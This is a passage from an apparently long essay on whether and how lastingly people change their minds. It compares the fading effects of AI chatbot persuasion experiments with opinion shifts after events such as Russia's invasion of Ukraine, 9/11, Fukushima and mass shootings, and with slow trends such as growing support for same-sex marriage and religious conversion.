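The 14% is a rough figure, because the remaining shift could plausibly be from 0.4 to 3.3 points. Even so, it is more than a steady rate of loss would leave. If 40% of a shift survived the first month and the same fraction survived each later month, only one ten-thousandth of it would be left after ten months. Most of the loss seems to come early and a small remainder stays, as happened with the newspaper columns. The comparison isn't exact, since the two studies used different models. OpenAI's 2024 test of spoken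 conversations found a much faster loss, with an effect of only 0.8% after a week.

The conspiracy results faded less in two months than the policy results did in one, so timing doesn't explain the difference. The subject matter may. Someone who learns that their main evidence for a conspiracy theory is wrong may hear nothing more about it for months, while someone who changes their mind about a government policy will probably soon hear the other side's case in the news or from friends. This would also fit the short-lived effect of releasing Obama's birth certificate.

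The style of conversation might also affect how long shifts last. The chatbot in the conspiracy experiments answered the reasons each person had written down, so people may have remembered that one of their own reasons had not held up. Tailoring added very little to immediate shifts in the policy experiments, but it could still help shifts last. None of these studies tested either explanation directly.

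### Paid attention and polite answers

Participants in the contest earned about £12 an hour, and their conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes. Few campaigns could hold people's attention that long. Participants in the 2025 experiments did show some willingness to talk, averaging seven turns of conversation when they needed only two to be paid. But they had signed up to take surveys, and the much smaller effect in the eight-week field trial suggests that an assigned conversation is a favourable setting for a chatbot.

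Participants might also report a change of mind to please the researchers, since anyone who has just heard fifteen minutes of arguments for a policy can guess which answer would count as success. But people who talked to human persuaders could make the same guess, so politeness can't easily explain why the AI did better. It also doesn't explain why people gave away part of their own bonus. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, people who wanted to please the researchers should have changed both what they said they believed and what they would post, but after arguments for a theory they mostly changed only their beliefs.

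The shifts that remained after five to ten months are also hard to explain as politeness, but politeness could account for some of the immediate shift. If so, part of the shift that later faded was never a change of mind, and the real changes were smaller but more durable than the percentages suggest.

### Whether text can supply surprising evidence

Step 2 of the four-step reasoning is that text cannot supply the kind of evidence needed for large shifts in belief. This is wrong about what people believe when a conversation ends. Typed conversations moved one person in six by 40 points or more on a conspiracy theory, and brought nearly half of a policy's opponents to the other side. Step 2 is more accurate about what people believe a year later, at least for policies, but the surviving evidence about human persuaders in the same contest is no more encouraging.

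The evidence in these conversations came in small pieces. As a simplification, suppose agreement with a policy is a probability, and an AI moves someone from 40% to 53% with 37 independent claims. The claims would have a combined Bayes factor of about 1.7, or an average of only about 1.014 each. By that measure, people discount each claim very heavily, as they should when they don't know who chose it or why. The number of claims produces the shift, so none of them has to be surprising.

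None of the trials measured how surprised people felt, but Costello and colleagues asked how much information was new to them. People reported more new information from the AI that argued for a conspiracy theory (6.2 on a ten-point scale) than from the one that argued against it (5.1). The researchers suggest that arguments for a theory may seem more informative because they violate expectations. Yet the AI that argued against the theory produced more than twice as many shifts of 40 points or more, even though people reported less new information from it.

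## How public opinion responds to sudden events

Most of the change in opinion that a chatbot produces in a conversation about policy wears off within a year. People who think events are more powerful can point to Finland, where opinion on NATO changed within weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and has mostly stayed changed. But an account of how events change minds also has to explain why Russia's attacks on Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 had no lasting effect on what Finns thought about NATO.

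### Attention and belief

In the 1980s the American political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments suddenly take up problems they have ignored for years. He thought a problem usually needs a push, which he called a focusing event. This could be a disaster, "a powerful symbol that catches on" or something in a policymaker's own life. Before a law can pass, somebody also needs to have a workable solution ready, and politicians need a reason to act. Kingdon thought all of these came together only for short periods.

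Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's idea was too broad. Birkland's definition covers sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal a risk of greater harm. The harm falls mainly on one place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. An oil spill fits this definition, but a slow rise in diabetes deaths doesn't, even if far more people die.

Focusing events matter because policy is otherwise stable. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes an explanation for this stability by the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones. They noticed that a "policy monopoly" often controls both how people define an issue and which institutions deal with it, and that little changes until the monopoly breaks down.

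These theories are about what people attend to, which can change while their beliefs stay the same. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, by Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020), found that legislators introduced about 15% more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting in their American state. Per death, mass shootings had about 80 times as much effect on the number of bills as ordinary gun murders. But where Republicans controlled the legislature, the laws that passed tended to loosen gun restrictions. The shootings led legislators on both sides to act on beliefs they already held.

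Attention can also change how people answer a poll question without changing what they believe about the facts. Ostrom, Kraitzman and colleagues (2018) found that the economy, terrorism and the war in Iraq each strongly affected George W. Bush's approval rating when that issue was prominent. Someone who always thought Bush was good on terrorism and bad on the economy could approve of him one year and disapprove the next, depending on which issue was in the news. We expect this kind of shift to fade when the news turns to other issues, whereas a change of belief could last longer. Persistence therefore helps to distinguish the two, although people can also forget what they have learned.

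### Comparing people interviewed before and after

Most natural experiments on public opinion depend on a dramatic event happening while a survey is under way. *Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2020) explains how to use such a coincidence and demonstrates the method with the attack on the French satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, in which gunmen killed twelve people on 7 January 2015. The European Social Survey was interviewing people across France from October 2014 to March 2015.

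The method has five steps:

1. Split people by interview date, leaving out anyone interviewed on the day of the attack.
2. Compare the two groups' average answers. People interviewed afterwards rated their satisfaction with the government 0.88 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, which is almost half a standard deviation.
3. Check that the groups are otherwise alike. In France they weren't. The people interviewed after the attack were younger, better educated and less likely to have voted for the governing party.
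4. Correct for the differences. Muñoz and colleagues kept only interviews from the 20 days on either side of the attack and gave extra weight to some people so that the groups matched. This left 301 people out of 1,867, and the difference in satisfaction was 1.07 points.
5. Run the same comparison where there should be no effect, such as on an earlier date or in a previous year's survey.

The mismatch in step 3 is common. Retired people are often at home when the interviewer first calls, while people with jobs may take several visits, so later interviews include more people who are hard to reach. Muñoz and colleagues found this pattern in 18 of 21 countries.

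Other problems are harder to correct. Opinion may already have been changing before the event, or something else may have happened at the same time. The 2016 attack in Nice, for example, took place on Bastille Day, when French people might feel warmer towards their country anyway. Someone may also choose the timing, as when a newspaper holds a scandal until it will do the most damage. An event can also affect who is willing to be interviewed, and Müller's dissertation uses the *Charlie Hebdo* attack to work out how to separate that effect from real changes of opinion.

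The most important problem for the comparison with arguments is what Muñoz and colleagues call "collateral events". After an attack, the government makes a statement, the opposition decides whether to support it, and journalists decide how to cover it. In France, politicians from every party joined huge demonstrations. The method can't separate the effect of these responses from the effect of the killings, so the 1.07 points combine both.

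Researchers don't always make the recommended checks. Of 44 published studies that Muñoz and colleagues reviewed, only 11 looked at whether opinion was already changing before the event, and only 8 analysed who had failed to respond. The usual significance calculations may also be unreliable. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries. These calculations should produce a false positive 5% of the time, but they did so more than twice as often. A single before-and-after result that barely reaches statistical significance is therefore weak evidence.

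### Finland and three Russian attacks

Since 2005, surveys for Finland's Ministry of Defence have repeatedly asked whether Finland should seek to join NATO. In *Public opinion and NATO*, Weckman (2023) compared the answers before and after three Russian attacks. After the 2008 war in Georgia, support rose only slightly, perhaps by chance, and more people said they were unsure. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, support rose more clearly but soon declined again. Weckman suspects that people had stopped paying attention as the conflict dragged on.

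The full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 had a far greater effect. In January fewer than a third of Finns had wanted to join. By the end of February it was 53%, according to The Japan Times (2022), with 28% opposed. In the second and third weeks of the war it was 60%, up from 26% the previous autumn, as EVA's *Russia's invasion of Ukraine shifted the opinion of a majority of Finns* (2022) reports. (EVA is a Finnish business think tank.)

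Support kept growing after Finland applied for membership in May. That autumn, 78% viewed membership favourably and 8% unfavourably, according to EVA (2023). After Finland's first year in the alliance, 83% told University of Helsinki researchers that they would vote for membership. Support has since fallen. EVA's *Alliance Under Scrutiny* (2025) found 66% favourable in April 2025, and the University of Helsinki's *Finns expect decision-makers to clear tensions in the international system* reports 73% for April 2026, down ten points in two years. The later figure may be higher because the two organisations ask different questions. On EVA's figures, roughly three-quarters of the rise remained after three years, though EVA had changed its question once Finland decided to join.

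Finland's shift has lasted much better than the effect of any message in the persuasion experiments, except perhaps the debunking of conspiracy theories, which nobody has tracked for as long as three years. But the shift didn't depend on the memory of one shock, because the war continued and gave Finns new evidence about Russia every month. *Increasing threats can change attitudes*, Åbo Akademi University's summary of Weckman's later dissertation, links support for NATO closely to how threatened Finns feel at the time. Doubts about allies also help explain the recent decline. By 2025 most Finns doubted that other members would come to their aid in a real crisis, and by 2026 only about one in ten thought the United States under its current government would defend its allies.

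Support for NATO rose among most groups of Finns in 2022. Men had long been more favourable than women, but that gap narrowed, and supporters of the Left Alliance became more favourable too. *The Russian invasion of Ukraine selectively depolarized the Finnish NATO discussion* found three groups on Twitter before the invasion: supporters of NATO, left-wing opponents, and opponents who believed in conspiracy theories. Afterwards the left-wing opponents began to share posts with the supporters, while the conspiracy group mostly kept to itself. The war had little effect on this last group, whereas an eight-minute conversation with a chatbot has weakened many Americans' belief in conspiracy theories. The comparison is rough because retweets measure which side people take in public rather than what they believe privately.

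In *Bottom-up foreign policy?*, Forsberg (2024) gives four reasons for Finns' shift towards supporting NATO membership. Opposition to NATO had been common but not deep. Before the war, Russia had demanded that NATO admit neither Finland nor Ukraine, which made the question of membership urgent. The invasion of Ukraine reminded Finns of 1939, when the Soviet Union attacked Finland. Finns also have a tradition of agreeing about foreign policy, so few people resisted once the majority had changed sides.

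If the opposition wasn't deep, the polls may make the change look larger than it was. Many Finns may have been like the 800 people in the invented ferry town who started just below the midpoint and needed only a small shift to cross it. The rise in "can't say" answers after each attack fits this, since it suggests some opponents were partway to changing sides. None of these polls measured how far each person moved on a 0-to-100 scale, so we can't compare them directly with the chatbot experiments.

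### Approval of President Bush after 11 September

On 10 September 2001, 51% of Americans approved of George W. Bush's job performance. Five days later, after the attacks on New York and Washington, 86% did. The previous record jump was 18 points, set when Bush's father launched the 1991 war against Iraq.

Gallup's *Bush Approval Ratings One Year After the Peak* (2002) reports that Bush's approval peaked at 90% on 21 and 22 September, the highest figure in Gallup's history. It stayed within five points of that for 16 weeks, then fell steadily to 66% a year after the peak. By then, 15 points of the 39-point increase remained, or about 38%. Republicans had solidly supported Bush since he took office, so most of the increase must have come from Democrats and independents. Their support didn't last, and by May 2004 only 13% of Democrats approved, compared with 85% of Republicans, according to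 Pew Research Center.

Political scientists call this kind of rise in a president's approval a "rally round the flag" effect. It is unclear what Americans had learned about Bush in five days. Some may have admired how he responded. Others may have thought it wrong to criticise a president during a national emergency, in which case their answers to pollsters changed more than their opinions of him did.

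The timing of the polls lets us roughly separate the effect of the event from that of one famous speech about it. Bush called for a war on terrorism in an address to the nation the evening before the record poll began. Moore, in *Bush Job Approval Highest in Gallup History*, reports that approval rose only four points from the weekend before, though Bush had little room to rise further. The other 35 points came earlier, but they also followed shorter speeches by Bush and several days of continuous television coverage.

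The September 11 attacks frightened Americans, but arguments did more than the attacks themselves to direct that fear at Iraq. About three-quarters of Americans later supported invading Iraq, which had not carried out the attacks. Gershkoff and Kushner argue that patriotism alone can't explain such high support, and they attribute most of it to the Bush administration's rhetoric, which repeatedly linked Saddam Hussein with terrorism.

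A president's words have occasionally seemed to start a rally too. Harry Truman's approval ratings stayed up for 36 weeks after he proposed sending aid to Europe. That is the second-longest rally on Gallup's list, though pollsters ran too few surveys in the 1940s to measure it reliably.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Over the next few weeks the polling network WIN-Gallup International asked people in 47 countries what they thought of nuclear power and what they had thought before the accident. Support fell from 57% to 49% on average, and in Japan from 62% to 39%. The true drops may have been larger or smaller, because people often misremember their old opinions.

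Gallup found that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear power just before the Fukushima accident, and the same share did a year later. Americans had seen the same pictures of exploding reactor buildings as people elsewhere, but they could think of an earthquake and tsunami across the Pacific as a danger only to other people.

Germany's government reacted most strongly. In 2010 Angela Merkel's coalition had extended the lives of the country's reactors. Within days of the accident it ordered the oldest to close, and that summer parliament voted by a large majority to abandon nuclear power by 2022. Yet most Germans had opposed nuclear power for years, and an earlier government had already passed a law to phase it out. The accident seems to have changed government policy more than public opinion.

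Opinion later moved back towards nuclear power as people faced new problems. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices, a poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* in early 2023 found 51% of Japanese people in favour of restarting reactors, the first majority since the Fukushima accident. When Germany closed its last reactors that April, 59% of Germans polled for the broadcaster ARD said it was the wrong decision.

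### Terrorist attacks

Researchers have studied terrorism more than any other kind of sudden event. *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt, 2022) combined 326 studies of more than 400,000 people. Terrorism was associated with more hostility to outsiders (a correlation of 0.13), more conservative attitudes (0.13) and more support for the nation and its leaders (0.09). Godefroidt translates the first two correlations into a shift of about 7 points on a 100-point scale of warmth towards a group.

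Even that figure is probably too high for an actual attack. Many of the studies found that people who worry about terrorism have more conservative views, but the views could cause the worry. Studies that exposed people to a particular act of violence, or interviewed them before and after one, found correlations of 0.04 for hostility and 0.07 for conservatism, or about 2 and 4 points by the same conversion. Most chatbots had a larger effect in a nine-minute conversation about policy, although the questions were different and news of an attack reaches nearly everyone.

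The evidence for a rally effect depends heavily on 11 September. Studies of those attacks found an average correlation of 0.22 with support for the nation and its leaders, compared with 0.06 in other studies. In Israel the average was almost exactly zero. Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024), in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust*, similarly conclude that much of the European evidence for rallies came from "outlier" cases such as *Charlie Hebdo*.

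In monthly surveys in Britain, the share of people who said the risk of terrorism was getting worse rose from about 52% before three attacks between 2005 and 2013 to more than 75% in the days afterwards. After the London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people, the increase lasted for at least four months. After the failed car bombing at Glasgow airport in 2007 and the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013, it mostly disappeared within about a month, as did the news coverage.

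If these attacks affected people because they were surprising, each new one should have less effect as people came to expect them. Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez tested this in *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?* The effects seemed to shrink over time, but the early studies were disproportionately American and often about 11 September. Once the researchers allowed for this, the trend disappeared, and the number of earlier attacks made no clear difference either.

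They then compared two attacks at London Bridge, in June 2017 and November 2019. Both came during election campaigns, when tens of thousands of people were using a website that matched voters with parties. People who used the site in the days after each attack were more supportive of surveillance and immigration restrictions than those who used it in the days before. The effects were about the same size both times, though there had been several other attacks in Britain by 2019. This is some evidence against step 1, in which surprise is essential, but it isn't conclusive, because terrorist attacks are still rare enough in Britain that each one may come as a shock.

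### Mass shootings and extreme weather

In October 2011, 43% of Americans told Gallup that they wanted stricter laws on gun sales. In December 2012, days after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, 58% did. Ten months later, the share had fallen to 49%. Support also rose after the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, from 52% the previous autumn to 66%, then fell to 57% within months.

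About 40% of the increase after each shooting remained by the next autumn, similar to the share of the rise in Bush's approval that remained a year after its peak. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, about 14% of the AI's effect on policy views remained after a typical gap of ten months. The effects of events may therefore fade more slowly than those of arguments, but the comparison favors events, because Americans hear about more shootings every year, while people who have talked to a chatbot get no reminders.

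Researchers disagree about whether a nearby mass shooting affects Democrats and Republicans in the same way. Newman and Hartman, in *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control*, found that people who lived near a shooting were more likely to want stricter gun laws, whichever party they supported. Barney and Schaffner re-examined the question using surveys that had interviewed the same people more than once, and found that Democrats near a shooting became more supportive of gun control and Republicans less. If they are right, the average effect combines opposite changes in the two parties, a pattern that the experiments with written evidence almost never found.

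The effects of extreme weather on beliefs about climate change are weaker still. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe et al., 2019) reviewed 73 papers and found mixed results, with some support for a weak effect of local temperatures and extreme events. The papers measured so many different things that they were hard to compare.

Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) studied how Californians voted on costly environmental measures after wildfires. Support was 5 to 6 percentage points higher within 5 kilometres of a recent fire and almost unchanged beyond 15 kilometres. Nearly all of the effect was in areas that voted Democratic.

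In 2025 Cologna and colleagues published a survey of more than 70,000 people in 68 countries. For most kinds of extreme weather, support for climate policies was no higher in places that had suffered more of it. People who blamed climate change for the weather were more supportive. Their explanation of the weather may have made them want a policy, or people who already cared about the climate may have been more likely to blame climate change.

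### What the successful events had in common

| Event and opinion | Before | Just after | Later | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Ukraine: Finns who favour NATO membership | 26% | 60% | 66% after three years | Most groups, including left-wing voters |
| 11 September: Americans who approve of Bush | 51% | 90% | 66% after a year | Mainly Democrats and independents |
| Fukushima: Japanese who favour nuclear power | 62% (from memory) | 39% | 51% for restarting reactors after 12 years | Japanese far more than Americans |
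| Sandy Hook: Americans who want stricter gun laws | 43% | 58% | 49% after ten months | Disputed |
| A typical terrorist attack: attitudes to outsiders and security | – | About 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale | Varies with news coverage | Stronger effects in American studies |
| Extreme weather: climate beliefs | – | Weak or none | Unclear | Near wildfires, mainly Democratic areas |

One difference is how clear the cause was. Finns had no doubt about who had invaded Ukraine. After a mass shooting, Americans argue over whether to blame guns or mental illness, and people can't tell from watching a flood whether climate change contributed to it.

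An event is also more likely to change opinion if there is a specific response that people can support. Finland had been discussing NATO membership for decades, so the option was ready, as Kingdon would expect. German voters could back a nuclear phase-out that an earlier government had already designed. After a heatwave, the possible policies range from carbon taxes to air conditioning, and none of them would prevent the next heatwave.

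Agreement among leaders is harder to assess because it can follow a shift in public opinion as well as cause one. In 2001 leading Democrats supported Bush, and opinion began to split again as they stopped. But in Finland, according to Forsberg, most leaders changed their position on joining NATO only after the public had. In March 2022, 48% of Finns said they would want to join even if the country's leaders didn't, far more than had wanted to join at all the previous autumn.

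Partisanship is probably the best-supported difference between these cases. Guns and climate change divide American parties more than almost any other issue, and events related to them seem to move each side in its own direction or not at all. Finnish parties had also disagreed about NATO, but few voters had built their political identity around the question.

With so few cases, these explanations are only plausible. Conditions that favoured a success are easy to find afterwards, and they tend to occur together. For example, a clear cause makes it easier for leaders to agree, and leaders already had less to disagree about if the issue was not very partisan.

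Several of the conditions depend on how people interpret the event, which arguments can influence. Birkland thinks an event gives advocates the rhetorical devices to argue more effectively for a change they already wanted. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes how advocates use stories to establish what an event means, and points out that COVID-19 arrived with a great deal of information and misinformation. This fits Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, in which people are most open to a new story when their old one can't explain what has just happened. For example, a Finn could have seen the invasion of Ukraine as a reason to join NATO, or as a reason to stay out because joining would provoke Russia, an argument that had persuaded many people in earlier years.

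### Events that changed nothing

The events people remember are mostly the ones that changed public opinion, so people tend to overestimate how much a typical event changes it. For example, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is often cited because it changed many Finns' minds about joining NATO. Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008 changed far fewer and is easily forgotten.

Researchers have also written most about the terrorist attacks with the largest effects, which raises the average across studies. Germann and colleagues found that the effect of Islamist terrorism on political attitudes was 0.22 standard deviations when they averaged across studies, but 0.16 when they gave each attack equal weight. They had estimates for 15 attacks and plots, and for nearly half of them the effect could not be distinguished from zero. Even these 15 were prominent enough to be studied, while one count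 puts the number of Islamist attacks in Western democracies at more than 200.

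## Political conversion and slow change of opinion

Polls taken before and after an invasion or a shooting usually interview different people each time. They can show that a country's average answer has moved, but not whether any particular person changed their mind and kept the new opinion. For that, researchers need a panel survey, which asks the same people the same questions several times over a number of years.

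### How rarely people change for good

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two theories of why people's survey answers change. They used data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, which followed three panels between 2006 and 2014 and interviewed each person three times over four years. Under the theory they call active updating, a person who gives a new answer has changed her view and keeps the new one until something else changes it. Under the settled dispositions theory, she formed her view long ago, and her answers vary a little around it because of the week's news or a misread question.

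The theories predict different third answers. Suppose a man rates his agreement with a statement at 2 on a seven-point scale in 2008 and at 6 in 2010. If he is an active updater, the best guess for 2012 is 6, and his 2008 answer adds nothing. If his view is settled, the best guess is 4, the average of the two, because neither answer is a better guide to his real view than the other. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated how much weight the second answer deserves:

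third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

If φ is 0.5, people are returning to a settled view. The closer φ is to 1, the more of the change lasts. β measures how consistently people answer the question.

For most of the 183 questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and for 75 of them there was no evidence of lasting change. One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of them had changed their settled view, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer in the third interview. 147 did, so only about 18 people, fewer than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their view for good. This share was below 1% on most questions and no higher than 5% on any.

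The questions with the most lasting change were about confidence in the executive branch of government, confidence in banks, and the chances of finding a good job. During those years Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush and a financial crisis put millions of Americans out of work, so the things people were judging had changed. Party membership and churchgoing also changed more durably than private opinions, perhaps because the company people find in a new party or congregation makes it easier to stay. Most views on race, gender and family seem to have settled before people turned 18. People under 30 showed some lasting change in whether they were liberal or conservative, but the method detected none among older people.

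The method misses real change when everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, because the constant absorbs the shift and φ is unaffected. Careless answers also push φ towards 0.5. Small changes can accumulate, so if 1% of people switch to the same side of a question every two years, opinion will have shifted by 10 points after twenty years. The results still fit the persuasion experiments, in which most shifts in policy opinion faded.

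Gay rights was the exception. All six questions on the subject showed lasting change, so it is the best topic for studying what causes such change.

### Support for same-sex marriage

The share of Americans who told the General Social Survey that same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) compared this rise with changes in hundreds of other questions that American surveys have repeated over at least ten years, and found that no other attitude had changed so much or so fast. Views on abortion are more typical. The share who thought a poor woman who couldn't afford more children should be able to get a legal abortion fell from 48.9% in 1972 to 43.9% in 2016.

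Many scholars didn't expect the change in opinion on same-sex marriage. By 2008 its supporters had lost nearly three dozen state referendums in a row, and some academics thought campaigning for it would do more harm than good.

Support for same-sex marriage rose by 48 points over 28 years, or about 1.7 points a year, whereas Finnish support for joining NATO rose by 34 points in a few months.

Public opinion can change without anyone changing their mind, if older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, estimated how much of the change happened this way. They used nearly 40,000 answers to a related question, whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong, because surveys had asked it since 1973. If people born in 1950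 were more accepting in 2018 than in 2002, some of them must have changed their minds. If people born in 1990 are more accepting than people born in 1950 in the same survey, opinion will shift as the younger group replaces the older one. The table shows how much each process contributed to the change in the share who answered "not wrong at all".

| Period | People changing their minds, in points | Generational replacement, in points |
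|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

Over the whole period, changed minds account for about 58% of the rise and replacement for 37%. The shares don't add up to 100% because the method is approximate. After 2002, changed minds account for 79%. Support for legalising marijuana also grew a great deal, but Kiley and Vaisey found that replacement accounted for most of the growth in recent years.

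People's own reports give a similar answer. Pew Research Center (2013) found in March that 49% of Americans favoured same-sex marriage, up from 33% ten years earlier, and that 14% said they had changed their minds in its favour. Only 2% had turned against it, according to Pacific Standard's *Why Are So Many People Changing Their Mind About Same-Sex Marriage?* The net shift of 12 points is three-quarters of the 16-point rise over ten years. The match may be partly luck, since some of these people may have changed their minds before 2003, and others may have forgotten that they ever disagreed.

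### Contact, leaders, courts and arguments

The best-supported cause of the rise in American support for same-sex marriage is that more people came to know someone gay. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) followed 1,378 Americans from 2008 to 2016 and compared each person's answers with their earlier ones, so fixed traits such as upbringing can't explain the results. People who went from knowing of no gay friends or relatives to knowing of at least one became about 20 percentage points more likely to support full marriage rights. Support also grew among people who began going to church less often, stopped calling themselves born-again Christians or gained more education.

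Contact had a big effect on people who gained it, but few did, because most people already knew someone gay in 2008. The share rose only from 64% to 71%. Multiplying that increase by the 20-point effect gives about 1.5 points of the total 13-point rise in the panel. All the causes that Lee and Mutz measured together explain about 4 of the 13 points. The causation may also partly run the other way, because gay people are more likely to come out to friends who they expect will take it well. Lee and Mutz tried to allow for this statistically and still found an effect of contact.

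They found no sign that court rulings or famous supporters made a difference. Support for same-sex marriage didn't grow faster in states that had recently legalised it, among Democrats or Black Americans under Obama, or among Catholics under Pope Francis. However, Kranjac and Wagmiller cite a study in which people in states that legalised same-sex marriage were more likely to become favourable to it. They also cite one in which, after the Supreme Court legalised it nationally in 2015, hostility to gay people increased in states that hadn't passed such a law themselves.

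Rosenfeld thinks Bill Clinton's words did influence American opinion on gay rights. Support began its long rise among people of every age in 1992, when Clinton campaigned for president on promises to support gay rights. Until then, Rosenfeld argues, political leaders had been uniformly hostile, and most Americans had no gay friends whose lives might have given them reason to doubt those leaders. But large numbers of gay people also came out in the 1990s, so we can't use the timing to separate Clinton's influence from theirs.

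There is less direct evidence about arguments. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite experiments in which people became more accepting when an appeal challenged the idea that gay rights are a religious matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Changing views on same-sex marriage is often personal, poll finds* reports that about a third of the people in the Pew poll who had changed their minds said it was because they knew someone gay. Queerty (2013), quoting *The Washington Post*, reports that a quarter said they had grown more open or thought about it more, 18% said everyone is free to choose, and another 18% said it was inevitable. Thinking a question over and deciding that people should be free to choose is close to being persuaded by an argument, even if the person came up with the argument alone.

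None of these reasons is a public event. But a slow national trend could consist of many sudden changes in individuals. A father who learns that his daughter is gay may be astonished and upset, which is the experience a large shift needs according to step 1 of the four-step reasoning. If thousands of families have that conversation each month over many years, the polls will show a smooth line. Lee and Mutz's interviews were up to six years apart, so they can't show whether people changed their minds in an afternoon or over several years. The trend on same-sex marriage is therefore good evidence that national opinion can change without a shared shock, but we can't infer much from it about whether individuals can change their minds without a private one.

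Some of the growth in support for same-sex marriage has since reversed. In Gallup's polls, support rose from 27% in 1996 to a peak of around 70% a few years ago and is now 65% (Fortune, 2026). Gallup found majority support among Republicans only in 2021 and 2022. Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) reports that Republican support had fallen from 55% to 37% by May 2026, about where it was in 2015. Gallup (2026) interviewed only 1,001 people for that poll, with a margin of error of 4 points, so chance might explain part of the national decline. The Republican decline is too large for chance to explain, and it is hard to trace to a single event.

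### Joining a movement and leaving one

Lasting reversals are so uncommon in surveys that much of the research on them comes from groups that seek converts. Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, studied a small religious group on the American West Coast whose members expected God to restore the Garden of Eden by 1967. (They disguised its name, but it was the Unification Church, whose followers later became known as the Moonies.) Lofland and Stark observed the group from early 1962 and interviewed converts, their families and workmates, and people who had shown interest but never joined. They concluded that a full convert had to meet seven conditions:

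1. She has felt badly frustrated for a long time, for example in her marriage or her ambitions.
2. She thinks about her problems in religious terms, rather than psychiatric or political ones.
3. She has found ordinary churches unsatisfying and is looking for something else.
4. She meets the group at a turning point, such as after moving house, losing a job or leaving college.
5. She becomes attached to someone in the group, or already is.
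6. She has few close ties outside the group, or none that hold her back.
7. She spends a great deal of time with other members.

Friendship tended to come before belief. The missionary who brought the group to America recalled that when she converted, she couldn't agree with the message intellectually but stayed because she felt so good among the members. In America she first won over a housewife, then the housewife's two friends, the husband of one of them, and a man who worked with the husband. Lofland and Stark describe the last step of conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

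The turning points in this account are mostly ordinary misfortunes, such as failing an exam. They gave people time and a reason to listen, but they were not evidence that Eden would return in 1967. An event can help change a belief without being evidence against it, as Derek Black's exposure at college did.

Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten studies of groups as different as Hare Krishna, the Mormons and a UFO cult. Personal bonds were important in eight of the ten, and intensive involvement with the group in nearly all. Cutting ties with outsiders mattered mainly in groups the public regarded with suspicion. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, studied American converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement, and found little support for the model's seven conditions for conversion as a whole. Greil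 and Rudy add that many of the studies they compared never checked whether anybody's beliefs had changed. Some members of the UFO cult took an active part while privately doubting its teachings.

The political scientist Quintan Wiktorowicz gives crises a bigger role. In a study of al-Muhajiroun, a radical Islamist group in Britain, Wiktorowicz argued that people who joined had first gone through a "cognitive opening", in which a bereavement, a lost job or an experience of racism shook their confidence in their beliefs and made them willing to consider something new. This is the closest of these accounts to step 1, but it doesn't require a dramatic event, because Wiktorowicz thought activists could also create an opening by talking to people.

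Mary Beth Altier and colleagues analysed 87 autobiographical accounts by people who had been involved in terrorism. The writers more often attributed leaving their group to burnout, quarrels with its leaders or disillusionment with its strategy than to a loss of faith in its ideology. Someone can stop fighting for a cause while still believing in it, so the number of people who leave doesn't measure how many changed their minds.

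### A senator and his son

In March 2013 Rob Portman, a Republican senator from Ohio, announced that he now supported same-sex marriage. In 1996, as a congressman, he had voted for the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex couples. WUSF (2013) reports that he reversed his position after his son came out as gay. His son, Will, had told his parents two years before the announcement, according to the *Washington Post* report that Queerty quotes.

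Surprising and emotional news seems to have prompted Portman's conversion, but he learned almost nothing from it about marriage law that he couldn't have learned in 1996. It gave him a strong reason to care about the question and someone he trusted to discuss it with. It may have changed his attitude by changing whose interests he had in mind, without much changing his beliefs about the facts.

The two-year gap is also hard to interpret, because a politician's announcement shows only when he was ready to state his view publicly. Portman may have changed his mind within days and waited for a good moment to say so, or he may have needed two years of conversation and thought. National opinion was moving in the same direction over those two years, which made the announcement less politically risky and could have affected its timing even if it didn't affect his views.

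Portman's story fits almost every theory of conversion, since it involves a close relationship, a personal shock and time to think. But Matt Salmon, a Republican congressman from Arizona who also had a gay son, said that spring that he still opposed same-sex marriage. Learning that a son is gay can therefore affect fathers' views differently, though two families are far too few to show why.

### The flood that didn't come

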